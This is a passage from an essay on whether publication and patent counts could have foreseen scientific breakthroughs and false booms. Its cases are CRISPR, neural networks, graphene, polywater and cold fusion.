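Two published counts date the take-off differently. *CRISPR Technology* searched for CRISPR in connection with medicine and found more than 39,000 articles and 14,000 patents from 1995 to June 2024, with a sharp rise in 2008. *The evolving landscape of gene editing therapies for human genetic diseases* searched for the medical use instead of the mechanism. It calls 2005 to 2012 a nascent phase and dates rapid growth from 2013. Its citation figures imply that only three papers on the subject appeared in 2005.

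Research on CRISPR began to grow around 2008, about five years before growth in its best-known use, gene editing. An analyst tracking the word "CRISPR" in 2010 would have seen a small, fast-growing subject and might well have flagged it, but as a topic in bacterial biology. An analyst tracking gene editing would have seen a small field that relied on older, more laborious tools. Each could have correctly forecast continued growth without any idea that CRISPR was about to transform gene editing.

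A search for the name would also have missed the field's starting point, the 1987 report, which appeared fifteen years before the name did. Once the connection was public, publications and patents rose sharply. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *The Bibliometric Landscape of Gene Editing Innovation and Regulation in the Worldwide*, found 13,980 articles and reviews on gene editing since 1999 and attributed the field's rise mainly to CRISPR since 2012. *CRISPR Technology* reports that patents grew by an average of 72 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023 and journal articles by 50 per cent, but by then specialists already knew the technology was important.

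A search for missing links, like the search for unstudied thermoelectrics that found CuGaTe2, could in principle have connected CRISPR with genome editing earlier, because both concepts had names by the mid-2000s. But it would have had to pick out that pair from a very large number of others. A vocabulary of 10,000 biological terms contains about 50 million pairs, and most of those that no paper has yet joined are unjoined for good reason. Even a biologist given the right pair would have had grounds to doubt it, because nobody had shown that the CRISPR immune system could work outside microbes.

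### Neural networks: a busy field that looked dormant

Neural networks are the usual example of a neglected idea that came back. In October 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a vision researcher who recalled that Hinton's entry had an error rate of 17 per cent, against about 27 for its three best rivals. By this account, when someone asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, whether these models were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, he replied that they were exactly the same.

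Neural networks regained their lead in the research literature more than fifteen years before the ImageNet result, so publication data do not fit the account of a long dormancy. Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and related methods, and 65,522 on the rival "symbolic" school, which programs computers with explicit rules and logic. They used citations to compare the two schools' influence from 1935 to 2005. The symbolic school led from the early 1960s, but neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

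The search method may account for part of this lead. Cardon and colleagues chose their terms in 2018, and the neural-network list includes "deep learning" and other phrases that successful neural-network researchers made famous. The list also matches any paper that mentions an artificial neural network, whatever its subject, so it probably picked up many papers by engineers and chemists who used small networks as statistical tools. That would explain how the literature could be large while computer vision specialists gave it little attention.

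Someone reading the trends in 2011 would therefore have seen an established technique with a wide but unremarkable range of uses. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) follows a standard account of three waves of research, in the 1940s to 1960s, in the 1980s and 1990s, and from about 2006. The first lost popularity when critics objected that its models oversimplified biological learning, and a forecaster who knew this history could reasonably have expected the third to end in disappointment as well.

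In 2012, Hinton's team trained a neural network with many layers on graphics processors, using the 1.2 million labelled images that the contest supplied. The advance relied on computing power and large data sets, whose growth was visible in other records but not in counts of neural-network papers. Contest results were a better guide. According to Cardon and colleagues, deep networks began to disrupt one field after another, including speech recognition, from 2010, so somebody comparing error rates across fields might have had a year or two of warning.

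The counts caught up soon afterwards. Turker and Tan (2022), in *Scientific Impact of Graph-Based Approaches in Deep Learning Studies*, found that work on deep learning gained momentum after 2013. An index of new combinations of references would have been less helpful, because it would have ranked deep learning papers in the health sciences low just as the technology was displacing older methods. Bianchini and colleagues found that these papers were less likely than others to combine references in new ways, although their citations were higher on average and more variable. Researchers were mostly using the new tool on problems that their disciplines already had.

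### Graphene: early notice, then a flood of patents

Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms, and graphite is a stack of these layers. Physicists had discussed graphene since 1947 but believed that it could not exist on its own. Barth and Marx report in *Graphene* (2008) that 778 articles mentioned the word between 1990 and 2003. In 2004 a group at the University of Manchester, led by Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, isolated it from graphite. Their paper's title and abstract refer to atomically thin carbon and "graphitic films", so a search of titles and abstracts for "graphene" would have missed the discovery.

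The subjects associated with graphene soon changed. The table shows how many publications on graphene the Chemical Abstracts indexers assigned to various subjects. A publication can appear under more than one subject.

| Subject | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotubes | 69 | 77 | 103 | 106 | 124 |
| Electrical conductivity | 2 | 6 | 18 | 75 | 188 |
| Quantum Hall effect | 0 | 1 | 12 | 61 | 96 |
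| Battery anodes | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| All 30 leading subjects | 229 | 274 | 376 | 866 | 1,790 |

In 2003 authors mostly used "graphene" in work on nanotubes, whose walls are rolled-up sheets of it. By 2005 the total number of graphene publications had risen by only 37 per cent, but those on the quantum Hall effect, a stepwise electrical response that occurs in extremely thin conductors, had gone from 1 to 12. The total did not double until 2006. A breakdown by subject therefore gave about a year's extra notice, though an analyst watching thousands of subjects would see many similar jumps that led to nothing. The breakdown could also mislead, as publications on battery anodes had dwindled to two by 2007, yet batteries later became one of graphene's most promising uses.

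Graphene spread quickly because researchers equipped to study it already existed. Klavans and colleagues report that several communities working on graphite took advantage of the breakthrough, and that large numbers of researchers then moved from areas such as carbon nanotubes and single crystals. Many of the areas they left began to shrink. Nothing in the counts for 2003 had indicated this.

From then on, forecasting continued growth was easy. In 2008 Barth and Marx counted about 3,000 articles on graphene and saw the start of a boom, after those in fullerenes and nanotubes. *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* (2013) found 23,443 publications by February 2013. *The Golden Eras of Graphene Science and Technology* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) put the total above 127,000 by the end of 2017. The three searches differ in detail,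 but not enough to affect the conclusion.

The number of graphene patents grew even faster. Nguyen and colleagues found 176,193 by 2017, more than one for every paper. Some have only a loose connection with graphene. The patent database labels documents from as early as 1986 as graphene patents, which they suspect is due to aggressive tagging. The Chinese patent office accounted for 39 per cent of the total, twice the American office's share.

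Sales forecasts were extravagant and inconsistent. One industry report, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, valued China's graphene market at more than 4 billion yuan (about $611 million) in 2016 and predicted a world market of 100 billion yuan by 2020, or some $15 billion at the same exchange rate. A market research firm predicted $221 million worldwide by 2025, about one-seventieth of the first forecast and little more than a third of the 2016 figure for China alone. The two firms must have been measuring different things, so nobody can calculate exactly how far the boom fell short. But in 2008 scientists had high-speed transistors in mind, among other uses, and computers in 2026 still run on silicon. As with fuel cells, the patents recorded real research but gave little indication of whether customers would buy the results.

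Citations may have shown falling interest earlier than the totals did. If interest in a field is steady, each new document should eventually attract about as many citations from within the field as earlier ones did. Recent documents have had less time to collect citations, so Nguyen and colleagues simulated those that would arrive by 2021, assuming that publications would keep growing exponentially and cite older work in the usual proportions. Citations per document fell even with the simulated citations included. They conclude that interest in the science peaked in 2010 and interest in the technology in 2012, while the yearly numbers of papers and patents kept climbing.

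The decline is unlikely to come from the assumption of exponential growth, because that assumption favours the newest documents by crediting them with many future citations. The method still needs several years of later citations, so an analyst in 2012 could not have used it to identify 2012 as the peak. In 2013, before the method could have shown the peak, the European Union committed a billion euros to its Graphene Flagship, a programme meant to produce commercial applications within ten years.

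### Polywater and cold fusion: counting excitement

Two episodes began with false findings. In 1962 Soviet chemists reported a strange, dense form of water in narrow tubes. Few people noticed until 1969, when American researchers seemed to confirm the discovery. Other laboratories then began studying it, until they traced the odd properties to impurities. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed.

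Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, drew on specialists' bibliographies to count the publications in each.

| Year of the boom | Polywater (1969–1974) | Cold fusion (1989–1994) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 246 |
| 2 | 132 | 320 |
| 3 | 129 | 177 |
| 4 | 56 | 96 |
| 5 | 13 | 96 |
| 6 | 5 | 65 |

Ackermann looked for signs that could distinguish such failures from ordinary science and found four in both failures: one or a few founding papers, a rush of new authors followed by a mass departure, contributions from several disciplines, and a steep rise and fall in publications. A preference for journals that publish short reports quickly was a possible fifth. Earlier studies had suggested that a rise in the number of authors per paper was another sign, but Ackermann's results did not support this.

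Ackermann compared the failures with the average of all science, which mostly grows slowly and steadily. But breakthroughs also have founding papers, fast growth and a rush of newcomers from several disciplines. Graphene and the copper oxides had all of these features, and a study Ackermann cites of the first two years of pulsar research found several of them. Only the collapse separates the failures from the successes, and by then a forecast is no longer needed. Even a collapse does not prove that a field was mistaken, since research on copper oxides fell by more than two-thirds although it was not wrong. Ackermann calls for the same study of other fast-growing literatures.

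John and Fritsche (2013), in *Fullerene and cold fusion*, compared cold fusion with a real discovery from the same decade, fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules first reported in 1985), looking for patterns that might separate normal from "pathological" science. Barth and Marx found that the number of papers on fullerenes rose strongly in the first three years after chemists could make the material in quantity, and levelled off after about five. Unlike the number of papers on cold fusion, it then stayed level, with about 1,600 papers in 2007.

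Rules meant to exclude short-lived excitement may only delay its detection. Porter and colleagues' emergence score requires a term to appear in at least three different years. If the score is applied to Ackermann's counts, assuming a field of 10,000 papers a year, this rule would have excluded cold fusion in 1990, while excitement was still growing. The term would have qualified in 1991 with a score of about 23, against a threshold of 1.77, although output had already fallen by 45 per cent. In 1992 its score would have been about −16.

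The text of the papers gave much better information than their number, because a failed replication added one to the count just as a successful one would have. *The Britz "Cold Fusion" Journal Bibliography* summarises each journal paper and marks its result as positive, negative or neutral. Its first sixteen entries for 1989, in alphabetical order, include eight labelled experimental, of which five were negative, two neutral and one positive. This is a small sample, but all five negative results were published a year before the count peaked.

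Cold fusion has not recovered. In Britz's list, the yearly number of papers fell to 7 in 2005, rose to 24 in 2009 and fell to 2 in 2012, when the list ends. These figures may understate activity, because journals became reluctant to publish on the subject and its remaining supporters adopted names such as "low-energy nuclear reactions". *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) refers to a 2019 *Nature* editorial on a Google programme that failed to detect the effect. The subject still has defenders, and *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion, cites a 2023 article arguing that academics have misjudged it for more than three decades.

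### Quiet fields that stayed quiet

After a technology succeeds, its forgotten early papers look like signs that people should have noticed. But nobody appears to have listed the other unexplained DNA sequences reported in the 1980s, or the other families of compounds with two dozen papers in 1985. In 2006 the Chemical Abstracts registry held 211,790 compounds containing copper and oxygen, few of which were likely to become well known.

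Forgotten early papers also precede failures. Ten entries in Britz's bibliography are older than the 1989 announcement. Six of them concern a 1926 claim by the chemists Friedrich Paneth and Kurt Peters that hydrogen turned into helium in palladium, the metal that Fleischmann and Pons would use. Paneth and Peters withdrew the claim in 1927, after discovering that their heated glass let in helium from the air, but in 1989 an enthusiast could still have presented their paper as a sleeping beauty, unrecognized for 63 years. Publications on polywater followed a similar pattern, with at most 20 a year from 1962 to 1968 and then a sudden increase.

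The best available estimate of how often declining research areas revive comes from Klavans and colleagues. Among larger areas long past their peak, they found that about one in 3,300 grew exceptionally within a few years. To be sure of catching all four revivals on their first map, an analyst would have had to examine 13,150 areas, which would take one person about 26 years at half a day each. A looser rule that picked out quantum computing, despite its forecast of zero growth in 2007, would also have let through many terms that stayed rare.

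A label such as "dormant" can be a product of hindsight. Research on neural networks, for example, had been ahead of its rival in citations for years. This base rate therefore does not apply to all the misses. CRISPR was growing before 2012, and the copper oxides had too few papers to have had a peak.

### Which failures more data could cure

| Cause of failure | Case | What more data could have done |
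|---|---|---|
| No record yet | Copper oxides, magnesium diboride | Nothing, until somebody ran the experiment |
| Use in another field | CRISPR | Put the right connection on a very long list |
| Record misread as dormant | Neural networks | Shown progress earlier, through error rates and computing power |
| Boom driven by excitement | Polywater, cold fusion | Shown sooner that replications were failing |
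| Patents ahead of products | Graphene | Shown weak demand, through sales and licences |

Systematically testing known materials for properties that nobody had measured would have produced the magnesium diboride discovery, whereas better counting could only have detected it afterwards. For CRISPR, fuller text and better links between fields would help to generate candidates, but researchers would still need experiments to choose among them.

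False booms are the most promising target, because the useful information is usually public while the excitement lasts. Other laboratories confirmed Bednorz and Müller's superconductor within months, whereas most of the cold fusion experiments sampled from Britz's list found nothing. A yearly tally of successful and failed replications could have distinguished the two fields while both their paper counts were soaring. Software that reads full papers can now attempt such a tally on a large scale. The tally would not have been reliable in every case. Polywater took off in 1969 because an independent team reported confirming the effect.
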